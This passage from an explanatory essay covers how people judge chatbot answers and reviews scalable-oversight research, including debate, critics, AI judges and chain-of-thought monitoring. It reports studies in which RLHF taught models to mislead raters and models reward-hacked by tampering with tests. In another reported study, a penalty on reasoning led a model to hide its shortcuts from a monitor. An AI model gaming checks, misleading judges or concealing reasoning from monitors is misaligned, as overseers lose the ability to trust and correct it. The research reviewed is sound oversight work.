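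Length has a similar effect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, ran experiments with 301 Americans, who read a model's answers to test or trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. In one set of experiments, 179 of them saw explanations of different lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Other explanations gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

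Training can make wrong answers more convincing. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and a rater who can't spot a mistake will reward an answer that merely looks right. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers about a long text or programs it had written. RLHF didn't make the model right more often, but it made people more likely to approve its wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points for the text questions and 18 for the programs.

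That experiment used older models and hurried judges, so the size of the effect may be very different now. Suzgun and colleagues cite similar results from later work on political persuasion, the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. Developers can avoid rewarding plausible mistakes where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. Elsewhere, researchers are trying to give human judges help from AI.

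### Plausible content

People also judge a claim by whether it could be true. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science that only a few papers call by that name. ChatGPT said it was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone who had read the question could see that this was wrong, because Popper and Lewis aren't in the name.

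Plausibility is harder to use as a reason to *believe* a claim. When little is at stake, a friend sincerely saying something plausible is often reason enough to believe her, because she would normally say if she were only guessing. Magnus objects that a chatbot gives no such warning.

Gemini gave a plausible but false answer in 2025 when Finland's public broadcaster asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. It replied that none had been stuck and that the questioner might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had recently spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days because their spacecraft malfunctioned. A reader who doubted that astronauts had been stuck would have found Gemini's answer sensible.

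Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people make such judgements. They compared each right answer with each wrong one and counted how often a participant had more confidence in the right one. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% or 60%, while guessing would give 50%. The hypothetical reader in an earlier section, who accepts 80% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones, would do about as well, scoring 60% if ties count as half.

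The models' internal probabilities did better. A model gives a probability to each possible answer, and these probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones 75% to 78% of the time. The models' explanations therefore left out useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to seeing chatbots do well on easier questions would expect higher scores. The models are also old, so people may not overrate today's systems by the same amount. But the choice of hard questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

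Participants did little better when they could overrule the model. On the multiple-choice questions, they saw the model's answer before giving their own, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They would have done slightly better by always accepting the model's answer. Most of them had no special knowledge of the subjects.

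Chatbots could remove much of Magnus's objection by saying when they are guessing. In the experiments, people had much less confidence in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". When the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging whether the answers were right. Their own answers to the questions were no more accurate, since knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a reader the right one. Current chatbots differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know, so plausibility is a better reason to believe some of them than others.

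### Spot-testing

Suppose the woman who takes warfarin knows a good deal about it. She asks a new pharmacist ten yes-or-no questions whose answers she knows, and he gets them all right. A pharmacist who answers 95% of such questions correctly is about 600 times as likely to do this as someone who is guessing. She can then reasonably trust him about ibuprofen, which she knows nothing about.

Her inference depends on how people acquire knowledge. The pharmacist learned about drugs from courses and practice, which had nothing to do with what this patient happens to know. Magnus argues that it would be a coincidence if a source's reliability ended exactly where the questioner's own knowledge did.

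The questions a patient can check may also be the ones a chatbot is most likely to get right. She mostly knows facts that leaflets and websites repeat, and the model's training text is full of the same facts. When a fact rarely appears in those texts, she may be less likely to know it and the model less likely to get it right. Her ten questions therefore can't show whether the chatbot is reliable about drugs in general or only about commonly discussed facts. A chatbot of either kind would pass, so the likelihood ratio between the two possibilities is 1, however many such questions she asks.

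Magnus found a case where spot-testing made the answers worse. When he asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis at the start of a conversation, it replied that it had no information. When he instead began with inductive risk, a related and much discussed topic, it answered fairly well. It then produced several paragraphs about the thesis, many of them terrible. A chatbot's answer depends on the whole conversation, and the earlier questions apparently led ChatGPT to give an answer it would not otherwise have given.

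A chatbot that searches the web might find the few papers that use the name, so this example may no longer work. Suzgun and colleagues found a newer problem when they subtly altered facts in their news questions, so that a chatbot had to notice the mistake to answer well. Models that had scored 88–96% on the correct questions scored 19–70% on the altered ones. The most easily misled model accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

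This matters for spot-testing because the woman's questions contain few mistakes when she tests a chatbot on a subject she knows. She is more likely to include a false assumption when she asks about an unfamiliar subject, and the chatbot is more likely to answer as if it were true. Its answers can therefore be less reliable on subjects she doesn't know, even if it has the facts. The researchers wrote the false premises themselves, so nobody knows how much accuracy real users lose this way.

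Test results in one language may not hold in another. All six chatbots scored lowest in Hindi, averaging 79% compared with 89–91% in the other languages. They cited the English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and English pages often gave different details.

Spot-testing is still useful if the questioner asks about obscure things she happens to know, such as an unusual side effect she has had, and starts a new conversation before the question that matters. She can also ask the chatbot to check the assumptions in her question. If it fails on easy questions, that is still a good reason to distrust it on hard ones.

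### Comparing several sources

Independent witnesses seldom make the same mistake, so people trust a claim more when several sources agree. But Magnus thinks that consulting several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than consulting one once. He also asks why a reader who consults traditional sources as well would use a chatbot at all.

He is probably right about repeated questions to the same chatbot. Gemini's answer to Portugal's public broadcaster was very similar to its answer in Finnish, and both included the claim that no astronauts had been stranded.

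Chatbots may be more independent of one another than they were in 2023. Suzgun and colleagues found that the six they tested relied on noticeably different sets of web pages for the same events. That makes their agreement better evidence that a claim is true, though two reports may still come from one press release. The poor results in Hindi also suggest that chatbots share some weaknesses.

Suppose two chatbots each answer 90% of five-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the four wrong options, an answer they agree on is right 99.7% of the time. If half of each chatbot's mistakes instead come from a misleading page that both used, an answer they agree on is right about 94% of the time. That is still better than 90%, but a reader who assumed the mistakes were independent would underestimate the chance of error by a factor of about 18.

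Magnus asks why anyone would use a chatbot. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A reader who doesn't know which of a hundred pages to open can ask a chatbot, then open the page it used.

### Links that support the claim

When a chatbot links to a source, people can check its claim against that source instead of simply trusting the chatbot or judging the claim unaided. Someone who can't test whether ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin can still open a health service's page and see whether it supports the answer.

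*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is one of the largest international studies of AI answers to news questions. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, and a significant problem with sources in 31%.

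The second figure includes answers that gave no sources as well as answers whose sources didn't support them. Gemini accounts for much of it, with serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini the average is 18%. The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since AI answers compete with their websites, but they know their own reporting well enough to see when an answer misrepresents it.

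The systems tested are now old. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months, although the later test used free versions and the earlier one mostly didn't. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% and 31% figures in July.

Other tests give very different results. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of public AI search tools, found that only 40–68% of the search engines' citations were accurate. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a test with 100 PhD-level research tasks, in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. In another test it describes, based on real Perplexity users' tasks,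 the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The studies used different systems, tasks and standards, so no single figure describes AI citations in general. Health questions may be especially difficult. Suzgun and colleagues cite 2025 research in which 30–50% of individual medical statements lacked adequate support from their sources.

A reader can easily catch some failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* found that 3–13% of cited web addresses were made up, and a reader who tries to open one will probably get an error. It takes longer to notice that a link leads to a real page that doesn't contain the claim. Finland's broadcaster called such links "ceremonial citations", because they give an impression of research without supporting what the answer says. In one example from the EBU study, a list of sources about the Gulf of America included an article on a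 mumps outbreak.

An accurate citation can also point to a bad source. ChatGPT and Copilot cited a Czech site that the army's secret service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. When asked why people hate Tesla, Perplexity based part of its answer on a satirical column without labeling it as satire. A reader who checked only whether the cited page supported the answer could have missed both problems.

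A reader can also spot-test a chatbot by opening a few of its links. This avoids much of Magnus's objection because she doesn't need to know the subject already, so she can run the test on the topic she is asking about. If one link in five fails to support its claim, she has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one failure by opening five at random.

### Links that nobody opens

People say they check sources fairly often. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, a survey in six countries, 33% of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the links, and 37% said they sometimes did. In a 2026 survey described by Press Gazette, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often clicked.

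Records of what people do look very different. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed a panel of Google users and found that when a results page had an AI Overview, the AI-written summary above the search results, they clicked a source cited in it on just 1% of visits. If a third of people had clicked a source on even half of their visits, the figure would have been at least 16%. The groups in the two studies differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

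The 1% figure slightly understates how much people check, because they can also open an ordinary search result. They clicked one on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They stopped browsing altogether on 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google may show them mostly for questions that need little further reading.

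A low rate of checking can be sensible, since a reader who checks only the answers that matter won't open most links. Readers don't need to open a source to learn how many countries are hosting the World Cup, for example. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 44% of chatbot users who click through do so to verify facts, a much higher share than among people who click from search engines or social media.

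People seem to check references rarely, even when their only task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The instructions didn't mention references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students clicked on only about 12% of them. They were mostly satisfied with the answers, including those from systems with poor references. Twelve students are too few to give a reliable rate, and the systems date from July 2025. Still, these students had a better reason to check than most people have at home.

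A link the reader hasn't opened can be some evidence for a claim, if the system adds links more often to true claims than to false ones. A reader who knows how often a chatbot's links support its claims can take that into account. Otherwise, she should give little weight to the number of links. Perplexity, for example, once listed 19 web addresses under an answer about an earthquake in Myanmar but referred to only three of them in the text.

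### Explanations that make checking easier

Researchers had hoped that explanations would let people accept an AI's good advice and reject its bad advice, so that a person and an AI together would make better decisions than either alone. In most experiments this didn't happen. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), by the computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that explanations often fail to help because they are useful only as far as they let a person verify that the AI's answer is correct.

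If a program marks the left-hand entrance to a maze as the one that leads to the centre, a person would have to solve the maze to be sure. If the program also draws the route, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Learning that the program had solved thousands of similar mazes, or which features of the picture had influenced it most, might make her more confident, but it would help her much less because it wouldn't show her whether this answer was right.

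Their argument fits the experiments on length. The longer explanations gave participants more to read but no way to check the answer, since most didn't know the subjects and the rules for the trivia questions prohibited looking anything up. The argument also suggests why links help so little in practice. A link lets readers verify an answer, but they may reasonably decide not to bother if they have to search a long page for one sentence.

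An explanation may also teach the reader something or reveal an obvious blunder, as ChatGPT's list of philosophers did. Some claims have no explanation that an ordinary reader could verify in a few minutes.

Designers can sometimes make AI claims easier to check. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot that analyses records of what people click on websites. Users can hover over any claim to see the steps and figures behind it. In two online experiments, people tended to believe correct claims more with these citations than with no explanation. When the display also highlighted inconsistencies, people believed incorrect claims less than with no explanation or with the program's code, though the highlighting did part of the checking for them. The researchers are cautious about how much these effects would matter in practice.

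A medical chatbot could do something similar by quoting the sentence it relied on and linking to its place on the page. The woman with the headache can compare a quoted warning with the leaflet in the packet, even if she can't verify an account of how ibuprofen affects platelets.

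## Checking claims that no human can check directly

Suppose an AI system analyses the records of two million patients and concludes that a new painkiller is dangerous for people who take warfarin. The system cannot quote an existing warning, as a chatbot can for ibuprofen, because nobody has written one. No doctor could read enough of the records to check the analysis. It is also hard to measure how often the system is right about such things, because nobody knows the correct answers. They may become known over time, but only after many patients have taken both drugs.

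*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes three levels of difficulty. A person can do some tasks herself. She can't do others but can judge the result, as with a robot's backflip. At the third level, she can't judge the result even after hearing an explanation, because it may contain a flaw too subtle for her to notice. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let weaker judges supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. Researchers want these methods mainly for training, because a judge who rewards wrong answers teaches a model to give more of them. A reader deciding what to believe has the same difficulty judging answers. Most of the methods are meant to keep content evaluation possible by giving the judge something smaller to check.

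### A debate over one line

Irving and colleagues proposed a debate game in which two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, and developers train them by having them play each other many times. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is right, honesty is the best strategy in the game.

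When the material is too long for the judge to read, the debaters may show her small parts of it. Suppose an official at a drug regulator has a 600-page report on a trial of the new painkiller and wants to know whether the trial included anyone taking warfarin. System A says yes and system B says no. B points to the eligibility rules on page 41, which exclude people on warfarin. A replies that an amendment on page 388 relaxed those rules halfway through the trial. B replies that the amendment changed only the age limit, and quotes its last sentence, which keeps every other exclusion in force. A has no further answer. The official finds the sentence on page 388 and decides for B.

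The official has checked a single line, and it settles the question only because A was trying to win. If people on warfarin had joined the trial, another page would probably show it, and A would have had every incentive to quote it. Suppose A would find such a page 90% of the time if it existed. A's failure to produce one is then ten times as likely if B is right as if B is wrong, which would raise the official's confidence in B from 50% to 91%. If A would find the page only 20% of the time, the ratio would be 1.25 and she could be only 56% sure. So she still relies on the sources, because she needs A to be competent and trying to defeat B.

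She would also have been unwise to stop at page 41, even though the question already looked settled. Irving and colleagues would end a debate only when one side believes nothing more it says could change the judge's mind.

Debate could help with the selective evidence discussed earlier, because an opponent can point to the 19 unfavourable trials that a chatbot left out. But the evidence that the debaters show the judge must be genuine. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

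They support the proposal with a comparison from the theory of computation. Let *q* be the question, *x* the first debater's statement, *y* the reply and *H* the judge's verdict. The first debater can win a two-step debate if

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, H(q, x, y) = true

More rounds of debate add more pairs of "there is" and "for every". A judge who can only do quick calculations can check the answers to problems in a class called NP. If she judges long debates between perfect players, she can settle every problem in PSPACE, which includes playing Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited. A novice at Go can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but she can watch two champions finish the game from there and count the score. Irving and colleagues stress that this is only an analogy, since people are less consistent than the rules of Go and trained systems don't play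 perfectly.

The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits and a simple program as the judge, which saw only a few pixels of each image. When two debaters chose which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This was an easy case because a pixel can't be misquoted or taken to mean something else.

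### Critics, smaller parts and readable proofs

A simpler method is to have a second AI system criticise the first one's answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critiques sometimes described flaws that weren't there. Larger models were better critics, but their answers were also harder to criticise.

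Elasky and colleagues tested critics on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of logic puzzles. They used five pairs of models, with the weaker model in each pair as the judge. In one pair, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, while the stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could solve 62.5%. The stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it. In some runs, a critic then agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. The judge then decided whether the answer was right.

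The critic raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs and made no difference in the other two. The scores give equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers, as the share that the judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge treated the criticism as testimony and summarised it. Those judges also checked the answers far less often once they were given criticism. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions were also missing in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

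If the critic is the better judge, adopting its verdict might work about as well as weighing its criticisms on problems with known answers. Without an answer key, nobody knows whether the critic is better, but a specific criticism is still useful because the judge can test it. For example, if the critic names an input on which a program fails, she can run the program on that input in a few seconds. In these experiments, a single independent critique gave nearly all the benefit, and longer arguments added nothing measurable.

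Another method is to split a task into parts that a person can manage. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls this *factored cognition*. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains a related method, *iterated amplification*, which combines the answers to easier subquestions and uses them as the training signal for a harder question.

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how splitting and debate can work together. Suppose system A claims there are 78,500 primes below one million. The true number is 78,498, but the judge has no time to count. She asks A how many are in the lower half of the range. If A gives the correct figure, 41,538, its total implies 36,962 in the upper half, which is two too many. System B disputes the upper-half count, and A must split that half again. After about 20 splits, they disagree about one number, and the judge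 tests whether it is prime. She can therefore catch the error with some addition and one short check.

Developers can also train a strong model to write solutions that a weaker one can verify. Kirchner and colleagues did this in 2024 with a *prover–verifier game*. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The strong model, the prover, then trains in two roles. In one, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the other, for wrong solutions that fool the verifier. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats. The aim is a prover that writes clear, correct solutions and a verifier that is hard to fool.

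This might remedy the problem with the training described in the previous section, which made wrong answers more convincing to hurried judges. However, Elasky and colleagues point out that the game rewards reasoning for being easy to follow, which isn't the same as reaching true conclusions. The game also needs training problems with known answers. Unlike Lean's kernel, a small verifier can read ordinary language, but it is much less dependable.

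### Debates with human judges

Researchers usually test debate by comparing it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that this is close to the everyday situation of deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer. In most of these experiments, though, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Few people would use a chatbot that was wrong that often, so consultancy may look worse in experiments than it is in practice.

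In early experiments, the benefit of debate depended on what the judge could see. Several experiments used questions about a long story that only the debaters could read. Short debates didn't help at first, but later ones beat consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. Kenton and colleagues (2024) added mathematics, programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. On these problems, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier benefit therefore probably came from debaters quoting passages that the judge had not read. Such quotes are useful to someone faced with a 600-page report, but they don't help much when the judge has all the evidence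 and can't understand it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. Each of the 507 participants got a question with two possible answers about a little-known scientific or technical development, such as mirror life or the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three statements of up to 100 words. Participants answered the question before and after.

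| Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then discussion among judges | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement for single judges was statistically significant, but it is less impressive than it looks. Only 41.3% of them were right before the debate, so a debate that just confused everybody would have moved them towards 50%. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people were right afterwards, and tossing a coin would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The voting results are harder to explain by chance.

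Discussion did not make the judges more accurate. Those who talked to each other were right 63.0% of the time just after the debate and 62.2% of the time after the discussion. Voting has the advantage of keeping the judges' opinions independent.

Even the best of these procedures gives only modest evidence. A single judge who is right 57.6% of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, and the weighted vote has a ratio of about 1.9. When Carro and colleagues kept only individual verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right, for a ratio of 3, but this discarded nearly three quarters of the verdicts. A reader who learns that a claim survived one such debate should be slightly more inclined to believe it.

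### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-number example, B can count the primes in each half, so it always knows which half contains the error. In many real arguments, an honest debater may lack the computing power to check a claim. The original theory avoided this problem by letting the honest side simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. With 50 stages, that could mean 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a quadrillion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, such as 50², or 2,500, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

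A worse problem is the *obfuscated argument*. Suppose A splits its conclusion about the patient records into 100 smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, and finding the false one would take more computing than either side could do. B may be able to tell that the conclusion is wrong, but if it has to choose one claim to attack, it will choose a true one 99 times in 100 and lose. Questioning A would not help, because A can't locate the flaw either. An argument with 100 true claims would look the same to the judge, so B's failure to find a flaw would no longer be evidence that there is none.

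In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), A, now called the prover, still splits the problem into parts. B, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to identify the false part. A may then dispute one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

If B knows that one part in 100 is false but can't tell which, it can give each a probability of 99%. If the parts are treated as independent, the probability that all 100 are true is then only 37%, so B has cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the flaw. To win, A would have to show that B's estimates are wrong, and it can't do that if it can't tell which part is false either. A could hide another flaw when it breaks down the disputed part. In a simple case that the paper works through, B's probability would then be off by at most 1/*q*², where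 *q* is the number of parts, or one in 10,000 for 100 parts.

The protocol can guarantee this only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the overall answer. The example above is unstable. If B had estimated 99.9% for each part, the conclusion would have had a probability of 90%, so a difference of less than one percentage point per part determines whether the judge should believe the conclusion. When the only known argument for a true conclusion is unstable, the protocol can't guarantee that honesty will win.

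We don't know whether most important claims have stable arguments, and we can't find out from the mathematics. Long chains of reasoning tend to be unstable because one wrong step is enough to ruin them. A conclusion with several separate supports is safer. If the patient records, a laboratory study of platelets and a small trial all suggested that the painkiller was dangerous with warfarin, a mistake in one of them would matter much less.

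### When the judge is an AI

People can't judge every answer a model gives in training or every claim it makes afterwards, so developers often use another model as the judge. That judge is also a source, with its own accuracy and biases.

AI judges gained less from debate than people did in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that just missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges already knew far more about the topics than the human participants did, so they had less to gain, but they could still be talked out of right answers.

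Carro and colleagues also formed panels of AI judges and let them discuss the debate. When all seven judges on a panel were copies of the same model, and so hardly independent, outnumbered judges who were right gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong adopted it only 8.6% of the time. This is some evidence against the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute. On panels that mixed different models and personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion favored the right answer.

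A less combative format may suit weak judges better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered accuracy in two stronger groups by 3.7% and 2.8%. Stronger judges apparently learned something from the conflict. Agreement between advisers can also hide a mistake that both of them make.

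AI judges may favour their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models did any of the tasks to the standard Epoch expects of its employees, but they still preferred their own output to better work by people. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this self-preference and sometimes made it worse.

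Suppose a model acting as a judge approves 90% of right answers, whoever wrote them, but also 60% of its own wrong answers and 20% of other models' wrong answers. Its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 4.5 if another model wrote it, but by only 1.5 if the judge wrote it. A developer who tested the judge on other models' answers and then used it to grade the judge's own answers would overestimate the effect of approval on those odds by a factor of three.

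AI judges also prefer longer answers and are influenced by the order in which they read them, according to 2023 research cited by Elasky and colleagues. The same research found that strong AI judges agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time. This figure measures how well a model imitates human judges, so it gives little reason to trust AI judges where human judges would be wrong.

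A judge may also react to the name attached to a claim. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) had six models rate statements that she attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. The statements sounded impressive but meant nothing, so neither speaker could be right. People in an earlier study had found the scientist more credible, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale, but the models mostly favoured the spiritual leader. When Guan reworded the statements in the vocabulary of physics, the leader's ratings fell in every comparison and the models mostly favoured the scientist.

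Responding to a source is sensible when the source has a relevant record, and Guan also tested how models respond to such records. She told the models about two people in an imaginary village who forecast whether the river would rise or fall. One had been right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. Based only on these records, a hearer should be about 90% confident in a new forecast from the first and 50% in one from the second, a difference of 40 points. The models' differences ranged from 15.5 to 41.1 points, and most of them gave the records too little weight.

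Five of the six models also trusted the better forecaster 18 to 30 points more about the hidden causes of events such as a recurring fever. That seems too generous, because skill at predicting a river is poor evidence of knowing what causes fevers. The better forecasting record barely raised these models' trust in claims about spirits.

To guard against these biases, developers can remove names from the texts, show each pair in both orders, and choose a judge from a different family of models. None of these is certain to work, since a model might still recognise its own style, and different models can share mistakes.

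### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A reader can treat this reasoning as an argument and check each step, and then it doesn't matter whether the model really reached its answer that way. She can also treat it as a report of how the model got its answer, which is useful only if it is accurate. She has to rely on it as a report when she can't follow the argument, or when she wants to know where the model got its information, for example whether it took figures from patient records or invented them.

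In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had a second model read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini as it worked on programming tasks. They were looking for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task, for example by tampering with a test so that faulty code passes. Reading the reasoning could reveal far more cheating than watching only o3-mini's actions and outputs, even when the reader was a weaker model, GPT-4o.

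The model's written reasoning is informative partly because nobody has rewarded the model for making it look good. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally broke this condition in one training run, when a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

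A developer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not produce a released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

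Suppose a model takes a shortcut on 20% of tasks, both before and after the penalty, and never mentions one it didn't take. If its reasoning mentions no shortcut, the chance that it took one anyway is 2.7% before the penalty and 8.3% after. To know which figure applies, a reader must know how the company trained the model. She can't learn this from the reasoning, because an honest model and one that has learned to leave things out may write exactly the same words.

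### A record for the procedure

If a claim about the painkiller survives a debate, a critic and an AI judge, an official who believes it has only checked one line or read one verdict herself. She trusts that the procedure would have exposed a false claim, so she needs a reason to think that the procedure works.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) describes what such a reason would require. It considers an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The company trains the system through debate to be honest. To rely on this training, the company would have to establish that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate means being mostly honest, that the system won't become much less honest once in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. The experiments with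 human judges relate mainly to the second claim and support it only weakly. The fourth is easier to establish in research, where others may repeat an important result, than for a patient who takes two drugs together tonight.

Researchers can test a checking procedure on claims whose truth is known before using it on claims that no human can check directly. In one method, non-experts use an AI's help to answer questions that experts can answer, and researchers compare the two sets of answers. This is called *sandwiching* because the AI's ability lies between that of the non-experts and the experts. Testers can also plant false claims and count how many the procedure misses. If it catches all of 300 planted errors, it probably misses fewer than 1% of errors of that kind.

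That record is difficult to extend to harder questions. In 2025 Engels and colleagues studied how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes stronger than its overseer, using four games and the Elo rating scale from chess. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, according to Elasky and colleagues, but the success rate fell in all four games as the gap grew. So a procedure's record with an AI slightly better than its judges overstates how well the procedure will work with one that is far better. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing whether a critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and whether the judge really checks what the critic says, before relying on the critic. Both tests need problems with known answers and would need repeating for each new model.

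For the claim about the painkiller, testers could run the same procedure on drug interactions that doctors already know about, using judges who don't know about them. If the judges confirmed that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin and rejected a dozen invented dangers, the official would have good reason to take the procedure's result on the new drug seriously. She should still allow for the known interactions probably being easier to find, since doctors found them without this help.

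## What is lost by depending on AI

An official who accepts the result about the new painkiller doesn't have the evidence for it, which is in two million patient records and an analysis she cannot follow. This is *epistemic dependence*, which means holding a belief when you must rely on others for the reasons that support it. People depended on each other like this long before AI. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists beliefs he holds without evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but not for all of them.

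Hardwig argues that a layperson has good reasons to believe a claim if she has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. This holds even if she could not do the expert's research, judge it or understand it. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through for herself would hold cruder and less reliable beliefs.

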